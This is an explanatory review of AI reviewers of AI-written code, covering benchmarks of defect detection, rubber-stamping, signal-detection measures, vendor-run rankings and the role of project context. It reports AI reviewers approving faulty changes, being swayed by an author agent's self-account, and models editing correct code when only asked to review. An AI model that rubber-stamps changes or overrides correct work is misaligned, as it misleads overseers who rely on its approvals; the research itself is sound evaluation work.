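# AI reviewers of AI-written code: project context, adversarial review and rubber-stamping

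## Code review when agents write the code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the project. Until recently, both the author and the reviewer were people. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit the result with little supervision, now write many of these changes, and other AI systems review them. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on GitHub data, covers more than 4.1 million merged changes reviewed by one of 25 AI tools. The author agent is the system that wrote a change, and the reviewer agent is the system that examines it. A reviewer agent is worth using only if it stops faulty changes, which is hard to judge from outside because an approval can follow either a careful reading of good code or no reading at all.

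*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM introduced inspection meetings with assigned roles. Open-source projects later moved review to mailing lists, and GitHub, a code-hosting service launched in 2008, made the pull request the usual way to review code.

A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, its page contains the author's description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The checks include automated tests, which are short programs that run the project's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many projects require the tests to pass before a person looks at the change. The reviewer then gives one of the three verdicts described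 in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. "Comment" leaves feedback without a decision, "approve" means the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" means the author should fix something first. Administrators can require approval before a change is merged.

### What tests leave to the reviewer

A test covers the behaviour its writer had in mind, so a change can pass every test and still be wrong. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) documents a case from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. An agent's patch passed a newly generated test for the reported problem but failed the official tests, which checked required behaviour that the new test missed. Such cases were common in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), which classified 893 runs of coding agents on the model Qwen3.6-27B by the first of the agent's own tests that passed. Even when the agent had run the module or file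 that held the benchmark's hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed those tests.

Better tests catch some of the faulty patches that existing tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, each with tests to check an agent's fix. SWE-ABS is a stricter set of tests for the same issues. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6% of the 14,446 agent patches that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones.

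No test suite can catch some other faults. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 agent-written pull requests, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. Some of the rejected requests did not solve the problem in the issue, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The figure of one half is already adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. The agents ran on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and had one attempt each with no chance to respond to feedback, so the rejection rate for current models may well be lower.

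Companies' own rules for reviewers point to the same gap. At Google, a colleague must confirm that each change is appropriate and does what its author claims. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* directs human reviewers to check the business logic (the rules the program is supposed to carry out), the maintainability of the design, and the correctness of new or changed tests. Checking the tests matters more when an agent wrote the code, because an agent that misreads a request can build the same misreading into both the code and its tests, and the tests will then pass.

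How well people catch such faults is disputed. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an IBM system on which inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests found 8. The lighter reviews of recent decades look weaker. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a Microsoft survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers in which finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code. But according to studies collected in *The End of Code Review* (2026), reviewers' comments are mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Stressing the weaknesses of human review supports that paper's argument that agents should replace human inspection, but the studies were done earlier by other people. A reviewer agent that misses most deep faults may therefore be no worse than the person it replaces.

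### From trigger to posted comments

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) outlines the steps that most AI review tools follow. Opening a pull request usually triggers the review. The tool gathers the changed lines, the code around them, and sometimes a map of which parts of the project depend on which. A language model reads this context and produces candidate findings. Some tools then filter out probable false alarms and rank the remaining findings by severity before posting them.

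A finding is a claim about the code that someone can check. One pull request in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark added a check to a Telegram library, meant to reject keyboard layouts of the wrong shape. The new line accessed the first row's contents before checking that the row was a list. OpenAI's Codex commented that the function would crash instead of returning "false" on a malformed layout, such as a list containing only the number 1. A human reviewer had made the same point.

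Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for one commercial product, describes each stage in more detail. A review can start when a pull request opens, after every later push, or on request. Several agents then read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step checks every finding against the actual behaviour of the code and drops those that do not match. The system merges duplicates, labels each remaining finding as important, minor or older than the change, and attaches it to the relevant line. The average review takes 20 minutes and costs 15 to 25 dollars. GitHub says a review by its own AI tool, Copilot, usually takes less than 30 seconds, so AI reviews can involve very different amounts of work.

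The filter can discard real defects along with false ones. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reproduces a reviewer's instructions, which exclude any issue that only "might" be a problem or that calls for interpretation, and send each remaining issue to another agent for confirmation. This spares developers many doubtful comments, but it also prevents the reviewer from reporting suspected faults that it cannot prove.

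Products differ most in how they post their reviews. Anthropic's tool leaves comments and a neutral status that neither approves nor blocks the change. Copilot also leaves a "comment" verdict by default, but administrators can let it submit approvals that count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A few days before announcing this, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub's agents can therefore write a change, review it and, where an administrator allows it, approve it.

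### Measuring rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving changes with little regard to whether they are sound, so that faulty ones pass. An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is doing this, because approving 95% of changes is appropriate if 95% of them are sound. The number of comments can't show it either, because a reviewer should stay silent on a sound change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. This doesn't show how many of those pull requests were faulty or how many faulty ones passed without a comment.

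To measure rubber-stamping, an evaluator needs changes already known to be sound or faulty, and has to count approvals of the faulty ones (false approvals) separately from approvals of the sound ones. A pure rubber stamp approves both at the same rate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system that automatically rewrites its reviewers' instructions, reports acceptance separately for patches that pass and patches that fail a coding benchmark. Only one of the reviewers in that comparison told the two groups apart.

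The research repeatedly uses three other measures. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A false alarm is a report of a defect that does not exist, or the rejection of a sound change.

In a simplified example, 30 of 200 changes are faulty, and each faulty change has one defect. This 15% fault rate is realistic, since Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original ones. A reviewer that approves everything is right about the 170 sound changes, so its accuracy is 85%, but its recall is zero and all 30 faulty changes are false approvals.

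Suppose that 30 of 200 changes are faulty, and that a reviewer catches a third of these, close to the rate reported in published tests of AI reviewers, and flags 20% of the sound changes. It catches 10 faults, misses 20 and raises 34 false alarms. Its recall is 33%, and its precision is 23% because only 10 of its 44 flags are correct. It is right on 146 of the 200 changes, or 73%. A reviewer that approves everything without looking is useless, but its accuracy is higher, at 85%.

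The example also shows that an approval can be weak evidence that a change is correct. Before any review, 15% of the changes are faulty. Among those the second reviewer approves, 13% (20 of 156) are faulty.

Precision depends heavily on the share of changes that are faulty. If 100 of the 200 were faulty, the same reviewer, with recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, would catch 33 faults and raise 20 false alarms, and its precision would rise to 62%. Test sets often contain a much higher share of faulty code than ordinary work does, so a benchmark's precision figure may not hold for a live project. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by using what they call balanced agreement, the average of the share of faulty changes rejected and the share of sound changes accepted. On this measure, the reviewer that approves everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, and the second reviewer scores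 57%.

All these numbers depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a defect. *CodeReviewBench* judges suggestions by what developers later fixed. A suggestion that matches no later fix counts as a false positive, even if it was a correct warning that a busy developer ignored, and a fix that matches no suggestion counts as a miss. Planted defects give more reliable but still imperfect labels. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested eight models as reviewers on 65 changes with a planted defect and 69 without. When the reviewers rejected changes without a planted defect, most of their objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or the code. A rejection can also be right by luck, if the reviewer objects to something harmless in a change that happens to be faulty. In that study, 295 of 308 rejections identified the actual defect,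 so few were right by luck.

### Ability to discriminate and readiness to flag

A reviewer can raise its recall by getting better at telling faulty code from sound code, or simply by flagging more of everything. Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with human observers, keeps these apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies it to language models, gives the standard formulas. Let H be the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, FA the share of sound changes that it flags, and z the function that turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Then

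d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, sensitivity, is how well the reviewer can tell faulty code from sound code, and zero means it cannot tell them apart. The second, the criterion c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before it flags something. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when it flags readily.

The reviewer that catches 10 faults and raises 34 false alarms has a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. The table compares it with two invented variants, one that only flags more readily and one that discriminates better.

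| Reviewer of 200 changes, 30 faulty | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | none | 85% | undefined | undefined |
| Catches a third, flags 20% of sound changes | 10 | 34 | 23% | 73% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Same ability, readier to flag | 20 | 86 | 19% | 52% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Better ability, same false alarms | 20 | 34 | 37% | 78% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

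Both variants double the recall. The readier reviewer raises 52 more false alarms along with its 10 extra catches, while the more able one raises no more than before. Readers cannot tell the two apart from a study that reports only recall. The astrophysics team, for instance, chose GPT-5.6 Sol as its reviewer because it detected the most planted defects, but it also rejected the most clean changes. Greater ability, greater readiness or both could explain that pattern.

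Instructions can directly change how readily a reviewer rejects work. One of the evolved prompts in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* contains the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass", which raises the bar for a rejection without adding any knowledge of code. The text under review can also change this readiness. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria and varied only how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking. Detection of wrong recommendations stayed above 99% throughout. As the account grew longer, the most susceptible model's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. The relevant result for code review is that readiness to reject shifted with no loss of detection. The near-perfect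 detection itself should not be expected of code reviewers, because the evidence against each wrong choice was always in plain view, which is rarely true of a software defect.

Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each at three effort settings, review 55 wrong and 35 correct Django patches, all of which had passed the original tests. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. Pooled, these counts give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8. The reviewers leaned strongly towards approval but were not pure rubber stamps, since they accepted 91% of the correct patches and 59% of the wrong ones. Their prompt encouraged approval, because it allowed a rejection only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Two of the three authors work for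 Trust My Bot, which makes a review gate of this kind, so they had little to gain from such an unflattering result. The labels are a greater worry, because 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong failed a test that may demand more than the issue asked for, so some of the 290 acceptances may have been reasonable.

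## How many known defects AI reviewers find

To count the defects an AI reviewer finds, an evaluator needs an answer key listing what the reviewer should find in each pull request, and a rule for deciding whether a comment matches an entry in the key. The key can come from human reviewers' comments on the change or from bugs discovered after the merge. To check for a match, the evaluator can compare the wording of the comment and the entry, ask a language model whether they raise the same problem, or run a test on code revised according to the review. Published detection rates range from under 10% to over 70%, partly because the models differ and partly because evaluators use different keys and rules.

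### Comparing the wording of comments

Early benchmarks scored AI review comments by how closely their wording matched human reviewers' comments. CodeReviewer, a 2022 model, learned to write comments by training on fragments of diffs paired with the comments people had left on them. Its developers scored it partly with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the short sequences of words two texts share.

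The two comments on the Telegram keyboard check show why this fails. The human reviewer and Codex warned of the same crash, but the human wrote that the rows might not be sequences, while Codex listed the inputs and error types involved. Zhang and colleagues scored Codex's comment against the human's on scales from 0 to 100. It scored 0 on BLEU, 7 on ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words in common, and 21 on chrF, which compares runs of characters. A fourth measure, which compares lists of numbers meant to represent each text's meaning, gave 55. That score is too middling to show that the two comments make the same point.

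*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked text similarity against expert judgement on a larger scale. Three experts were shown 1,000 pairs of reviews, each pair about the same pull request, and chose the better review. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts' agreement with one another was between 56 and 63. BLEU's agreement with the experts was between −35 and −41, so it tended to give the higher score to the review they had rejected. CodeReviewer had the highest BLEU score of any tool in the study but found only 11% of the changes that human reviewers had asked for. PR-Review, a tool built on general-purpose models, found 24% with a BLEU score close to zero. A model trained on human comments presumably learns to imitate reviewers' wording before it learns to find the same problems.

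### Human comments as the answer key

Researchers can keep the human comments as the answer key and change only the scoring rule. In SWR-Bench, a language model checks whether the AI review raises each problem in the key. This task is narrower than grading a review's quality, and people and models do it consistently, with kappa values between 71 and 87. The benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. In half of them, reviewers asked for at least one substantial change and the author made it. Zeng and colleagues found no such request in the other half.

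The best combination of tool and model, PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the requested changes, and 17% of its comments matched one. Both figures understate how well such tools find bugs. Only 32% of the requested changes concern the program's behaviour, while the rest mostly concern its structure and upkeep. PR-Review found 40% to 51% of the behavioural changes, depending on the model. The answer key also counts every comment on the 500 clean pull requests as a false alarm, even if it points out a real flaw that nobody had noticed. Zeng and colleagues reduced this problem by removing pull requests in which later fixes revealed flaws, but they couldn't remove those whose flaws nobody ever fixed. The models in this comparison date from early 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

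Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule in their benchmark, c-CRAB. They had GPT-5.2 turn each human comment into a test that fails on the code as submitted and passes on the code as revised by its author to address the comment. For the keyboard check, the test calls the function on a list containing only the number 1 and checks that it returns "false" without crashing. To score a reviewer, the team gives the reviewer's comments to a separate coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which revises the pull request without seeing the tests. The reviewer gets credit for the problem if the revised code passes the test.

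This procedure discards most of the 1,313 human comments, from 671 pull requests, that the team started with. Removing questions, praise and anything else without a checkable problem left 595 comments, and GPT-5.2 wrote valid tests for 481 of them. The team then gave each human comment to the coding agent and kept only those that led it to a passing revision, which left 234 tests on 184 pull requests.

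| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code (42) | Passed, tests that inspect its text (192) | Passed, all tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The reviews of all four tools together led to a pass on 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with a human score of 100% and describe a clear gap between people and tools. However, the human score is 100% because, when building the benchmark, they discarded every human comment that did not lead to a pass. No second group of people reviewed the 184 pull requests, so nobody knows how many of the 234 problems another competent reviewer would have raised, and it might well be far fewer than all of them.

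The tests are also narrow. Of the 234, 192 (82%) never run the code. They check the source text, or the list of functions the code offers, for the desired change. One pull request in PostHog, a product-analytics project, added a database field that could hold entries of at most 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without a limit. Claude Code also warned that the limit might cut off long names, but suggested raising or documenting it. Its review failed because the test looks for the unlimited type in the source. Zhang and colleagues defend this result by arguing that only the human's remedy solves the underlying problem. That is a fair point about the quality of the advice, but it means that, to pass, a reviewer must agree with the human about the remedy as well as the fault. A pass rate of 32% therefore understates how often the tool noticed the problem.

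The 42 tests that run the code come closer to measuring defect detection. Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 16 of them, although Codex posted only a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. Claude Code's overall lead over the other two came entirely from tests that inspect text, where a reviewer that makes more suggestions has more chances to propose the edit the human wanted. With only 42 tests, each worth 2.4 percentage points, small differences in ability could easily go unnoticed.

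The tools' comments can be useful even when their pass rate is low. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six randomly chosen pull requests and judged 77 (84%) useful, meaning that they pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. The figure therefore includes suggestions unrelated to defects. It shows that most of the comments were sensible and hadn't been made by the human reviewers, but not that the tools found serious faults the humans had missed. Six pull requests are a small sample for either conclusion.

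### Bugs that surfaced after the merge

A key made from human comments leaves out everything the human reviewers overlooked, and those are the faults for which a second reviewer would be most valuable. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, start instead from bugs that got through. SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, pairs reports of problems in Python projects with the patches that later solved them. The team works backwards from each patch to the pull request that caused the trouble:

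1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the report and the patch, and decides whether a more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented the problem. The team discards the case if the answer is no.
2. For the lines that the patch altered, the command "git blame" lists the most recent earlier change to each line, and GitHub's records identify the pull request that contained it.
3. The team keeps the case only if all these lines lead to a single pull request.
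4. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short description of the bug, which becomes the entry in the answer key, and labels its type and severity.

This process reduces the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified to 174 and the 2,294 in the full set to 584. One of the remaining bugs is in Django's code for turning web addresses in text into links. The code has to cut off punctuation that follows an address. It used a decoded copy of the text to calculate where to cut, but then cut the encoded original, in which a symbol such as "<" takes up several characters. It therefore cut in the wrong place and left stray letters outside the link. The two versions of the text appear side by side in the changed lines, so an attentive reviewer could have caught the mistake.

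The team computes two measures. The first is the known-defect detection rate:

KDDR = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_B) / B

Here B is the number of pull requests, each with one known defect, and dᵢ is 1 if at least one comment on pull request i identifies its defect and 0 if none does. This is recall for a key with one entry per pull request. The second is the usefulness rate:

U = (H + S) / R

R is the number of comments the reviewer made, H is the number that identify the known defect, and S is the number of other valid suggestions. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) separately labelled every comment as identifying the known defect, another valid suggestion or "noise". The table gives the average of their results for the 174 cases. "Self-critique" means the reviewer read its own first review and then revised it.

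| Reviewer | KDDR, single pass | KDDR, self-critique | Usefulness, single pass | Usefulness, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

The best systems found about a third of the known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, or about 14 of the 174, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A developer who judged the tool by its comments would think well of it, even though it missed 92% of the known defects. Pereira and colleagues conclude that teams should test a reviewer on known defects before deploying it, and use it to help human reviewers rather than to decide what gets merged.

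The four models in the table can find more than a third of defects under easier conditions. In this test they saw only the diff and the pull request's title and description. They could not open other files or run the code, which many commercial reviewers can do. The sample also favored bugs that are hard to find, because all of them had reached the released project despite whatever human review took place. With self-critique, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones, while GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%.

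Other features of the benchmark may make it easier than ordinary work. Pereira and colleagues write that their first step removes bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the change without outside context. If so, the benchmark omits a class of defects that real reviewers face. But they gave Claude Opus 4.5 no instructions about context, and told it only to separate fixes for faults introduced by an earlier change from everything else, such as new features and refactoring. It is therefore unclear how many context-dependent bugs remain among the 174. The third step does remove some difficult cases, because a bug caused by combining two pull requests, each harmless alone, traces back to more than one. The bugs and their fixes have also been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training.

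### Self-critique and the judges

In the self-critique condition, the model first reviews the diff as usual. It is then shown its own comments and told to look for bugs it missed, keep an existing comment when in doubt, and return a complete revised list. All four models found more defects this way, whichever judge did the scoring. GPT-5-mini gained between 7 and 13 percentage points. GPT-5.2, which started from a higher level, gained between 3 and 6 points, and its gain was not statistically significant under any judge.

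The two versions of *CR-Bench* disagree about whether self-critique makes a reviewer's comments less useful. In the March 2026 version, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) warned that self-critique finds more defects but adds noise. GPT-5.2's recall rose from 27% to 33%, but the share of its comments that were useful fell from 84% to 66%, and its ratio of useful comments to noise fell from 5.1 to 1.95. For GPT-5-mini, the ratio fell from 2.9 to 0.9, so more than half of its comments were noise. The November version reports that self-critique improved both detection and usefulness for every model.

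The choice of judge cannot explain the reversal. The March study used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the November study reports that judge's results separately for the same 174 cases. With that judge, GPT-5.2's usefulness after a single pass was 84% in March and 82% in November, but after self-critique it was 66% in March and 90% in November. The difference is therefore mainly in the self-critique condition, most likely because the revised agent wrote different comments. Self-critique improved detection in both versions, with very similar numbers. Whether a second pass adds noise seems to depend on details of the instructions, so neither the March nor the November result should count as a general law about self-critique.

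The usefulness rate is an unreliable measure. Pereira and colleagues had all three judges score one fixed set of GPT-5.2 comments with three differently worded prompts. The usefulness rate ranged from 15% to 99%, while the detection rate ranged only from 22% to 31%. One cause is an instruction in the "balanced" prompt, which was used for the main results, to label a comment as noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful and otherwise to call it valid. The "lenient" prompt lacks this instruction, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's usefulness rating fell from 78% with the balanced prompt to 15% with the lenient one. Gemini Code Assist's 78% also comes from the balanced prompt and is an average of individual ratings of 58%, 78% and 98%.

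People do not agree much better about which comments are useful. Three experienced developers sorted 60 comments by GPT-5.2 into the same categories, and any two of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority view on 72%. Readers can therefore put some trust in a claim that a reviewer found a third of the known bugs, but much less in a claim that four-fifths of its comments were useful.

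### Rankings published by vendors

Companies that sell AI reviewers also publish benchmarks. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a critique by the company DeepSource titled "Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins". In two benchmarks that use 50 pull requests from the same five open-source projects (Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak), the company that published the benchmark also won it.

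In *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, Utture (2025) ranks his employer Augment's product first of seven, with 55% recall and 65% precision. Tenki's *Code Review Benchmarks* (2026) ranks Tenki first of seven, with 69% recall and 30% precision. Neither company tested the other's product, but four other tools appear in both benchmarks.

| Tool | Recall, Augment's test | Recall, Tenki's test | Precision, Augment's test | Precision, Tenki's test |
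|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 41% | 32% | 60% | 51% |
| Greptile | 45% | 36% | 45% | 16% |
| CodeRabbit | 43% | 29% | 36% | 25% |
| Copilot | 34% | 25% | 20% | 19% |

All four tools have lower recall in Tenki's test than in Augment's, and Greptile's precision is about a third of what Augment measured. The products may have changed between the two tests, but the answer keys also differ. Augment started from a public key, found it incomplete, and extended it by reading each pull request and checking the added issues against the tools' outputs. Filling gaps is reasonable, since a correct comment that is missing from the key counts as a false alarm. But Augment's own tool was in the test, so deciding which extra findings were real gave the company direct influence over its own score. Using tool outputs to extend the key also favours bugs that the tools find over bugs that they all miss.

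Tenki's key has 122 entries, and a panel of three language models decides by majority whether a comment matches one. At least two Sentry bugs are listed twice in identical words, and some entries, such as a misleading code comment, are hardly the "real, production bugs" described on the benchmark's page. The page also describes the benchmark as independent, but the company that ran it sells Tenki. The headline claim is that Tenki catches 1.9 times as many bugs as the next-best reviewer. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Tenki leads Devin by only 41.7 to 40.9. Seven in ten of Tenki's comments match no bug in the key, compared with about half of Devin's.

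Each vendor's ranking of its own product is close to worthless as evidence, but the order of the competitors deserves some trust because neither company has much of a stake in it. By F1, both tests put Cursor first and Copilot last among the four tools they share.

### Models released in mid-2026

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or early 2026. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and found much higher detection rates. The team, mostly at Microsoft, built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages. Half of the tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before the merge. The other half contain a bug that people found only after the merge, which the team traced back to its origin much as Pereira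 and colleagues did. The team checked a random sample of 40 bugs by hand and accepted 37 as real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

Each model worked in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, with access to the whole repository and no hint that a bug existed. The model ranked its findings by severity, and three language models decided by majority vote whether any finding matched the known bug. The main measure is the share of known bugs that appear among the top five findings.

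| Model | Bugs caught before the merge, in top 5 | Bugs found after the merge, in top 5 | Before the merge, first finding only | After the merge, first finding only | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 48.3% | 36.2% | 5.8 to 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% | 2.7 to 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 43.5% | 29.6% | 2.7 to 3.6 |
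| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 45.4% | 27.0% | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 38.4% | 21.4% | 2.7 to 3.5 |

Across both halves, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model in February, caught 47.7%. Opus 5's reviews cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes on average. It caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs found after the merge, all of which human reviewers had let through.

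Yang and colleagues and Pereira and colleagues both tested GPT-5-mini, which allows a rough comparison between the two benchmarks. The CR-Bench bugs are best compared with the half of CRBugBench that people found after the merge. GPT-5-mini caught 33% of those, against 23% of the CR-Bench bugs in a single pass and 34% with self-critique. The model could explore the repository in one study and saw only the diff in the other, but nothing suggests that Yang and colleagues chose far easier bugs. If the comparison holds, the best reviewer of July 2026 finds about twice the share of escaped bugs that the best systems in CR-Bench-v2 do.

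Part of the improvement comes from longer lists of findings. Opus 5 reports nearly three times as many findings per review as Opus 4.6, which usually stopped after two or three and so rarely filled its five places. When only the first finding is counted, Opus 5 caught 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 caught 36%, averaged over the two halves. That gain is 6 points, compared with 24 on the main measure. Longer lists are not enough, since GPT-5-mini reports more findings than Opus 4.6 and catches fewer bugs. But CRBugBench contains no pull requests known to be sound and doesn't score findings that match no known bug, so its results can't distinguish a better ability to recognise faulty code from a greater readiness to flag things. A small experiment on a different task, in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), gives some reason for caution about newer models. When asked to review and fix five correct pull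 requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in 100% of runs and Fable 5.1 did so in 80%.

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent, Opus 5, caught 71.9%, and the two together caught 82.1%. The human figure, like the perfect human score in c-CRAB, results from how the benchmark was built, because the researchers took half of the tasks from bugs that reviewers had caught and half from bugs that they had missed. The combined figure is more informative, because it means that Opus 5 and the original human reviewers together missed 18% of the known bugs.

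Detection depends on the kind of bug and the kind of change. After adjusting for other factors, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection were nearly twice as high for severe bugs as for mild ones. The odds were about half as high in pull requests meant to fix a bug as in other pull requests, perhaps because the agent focuses on whether the fix works and checks less for what else it breaks. Larger diffs also lowered the odds. Human reviewers did better than agents on maintainability problems and worse on severe bugs.

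The 71.9% applies to well-known public projects, whose bugs and fixes may be in the models' training data. To check this, the team used the same method to test four of the strongest models on 800 tasks from two very large private code repositories at one company. Performance fell by up to 25.5%. Familiarity with the public projects may explain some of the drop, but fewer of the company's bugs were visible in the diff (23%, compared with 46% in the public projects). That difference explained a fifth of the gap. Across the public tasks, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the diff alone revealed it as when the reviewer needed other files, knowledge of the project or a run of the program.

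## What project context is and how a reviewer gets it

Project context is whatever a reviewer knows beyond the diff. A reviewer needs it to catch bugs that the diff alone doesn't reveal. The table lists the main kinds of context, each with a fault it can expose.

| Kind of context | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| The rest of the changed file | A new early exit that skips the clean-up code at the end of a function |
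| Callers and dependencies in other files | A caller that relies on behaviour the change removes |
| The issue or specification | A change that works but leaves out half of the request |
| Written conventions | A database query that the project's rules forbid |
| Past pull requests and their discussions | A design that the maintainers have already tried and rejected |
| Test and runtime results | A crash on an input that looks harmless in the source |
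| Code in other repositories | A renamed field that a separate mobile app still reads |

Human reviewers regularly draw on such knowledge. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 human comments on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's program misses many references. In one case, an agent had edited the documentation of a data-evaluation tool, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a more frequently used function in a file the pull request didn't touch. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and pull requests by people showed a similar pattern.

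### A change from seconds to milliseconds

In an invented web service, users stay logged in through sessions that expire. The file session.py contains a function that returns how long a session has left, and a pull request changes its unit:

```diff
 def time_left(session):
-    """Time until the session expires, in seconds."""
-    return session.expires_at - now()
+    """Time until the session expires, in milliseconds."""
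+    return (session.expires_at - now()) * 1000
```

The pull request also updates the function's test, which now expects 30,000 for a session with 30 seconds left. The fault is in worker.py, which the pull request leaves alone:

```python
if time_left(session) < 60:
    renew(session)
```

The worker runs this check every ten seconds to renew any session in its last minute. After the change, it renews a session only in its last 60 milliseconds. A check has less than a 1% chance of falling within that time, so nearly every session expires without renewal.

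A reviewer that sees just the diff can conclude only that the code, its description and its test agree. It could ask whether anything depends on the old unit, but it could ask the same about any change to a return value.

Suppose the reviewer also reads the rest of session.py, where the other functions return seconds. The change now looks odd, which justifies a question but doesn't prove a fault. The instructions in *AACR-Bench* exclude anything that only "might" be a problem, so a reviewer following them would not raise it.

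Given access to worker.py, the reviewer can identify the fault, the line and the consequence. It still can't determine which side to correct, because either restoring seconds or replacing 60 with 60,000 would fix the worker.

The issue text settles that. If it reads "The countdown on the login page needs milliseconds, so make time_left return them", the new unit is deliberate and the worker should be corrected. If it asks for milliseconds but also for existing callers to be unaffected, the author should have added a second function. But a reviewer that reads the first version of the issue without seeing worker.py has more reason to approve the diff than it would without the issue, because the diff does exactly what the issue requested.

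Running the tests helps only if one of them covers the connection between the two files. The updated test passes, and so does any test of the worker that replaces time_left with a stand-in returning 30, because it never runs the new code. A test that runs the worker with the real time_left on a session with 30 seconds left would fail. If the project has no such test, a reviewer that can run code could write one, but it would first have to identify the worker as a possible problem. An automatic type check wouldn't help, because both versions of time_left return a number.

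### Keyword and embedding search

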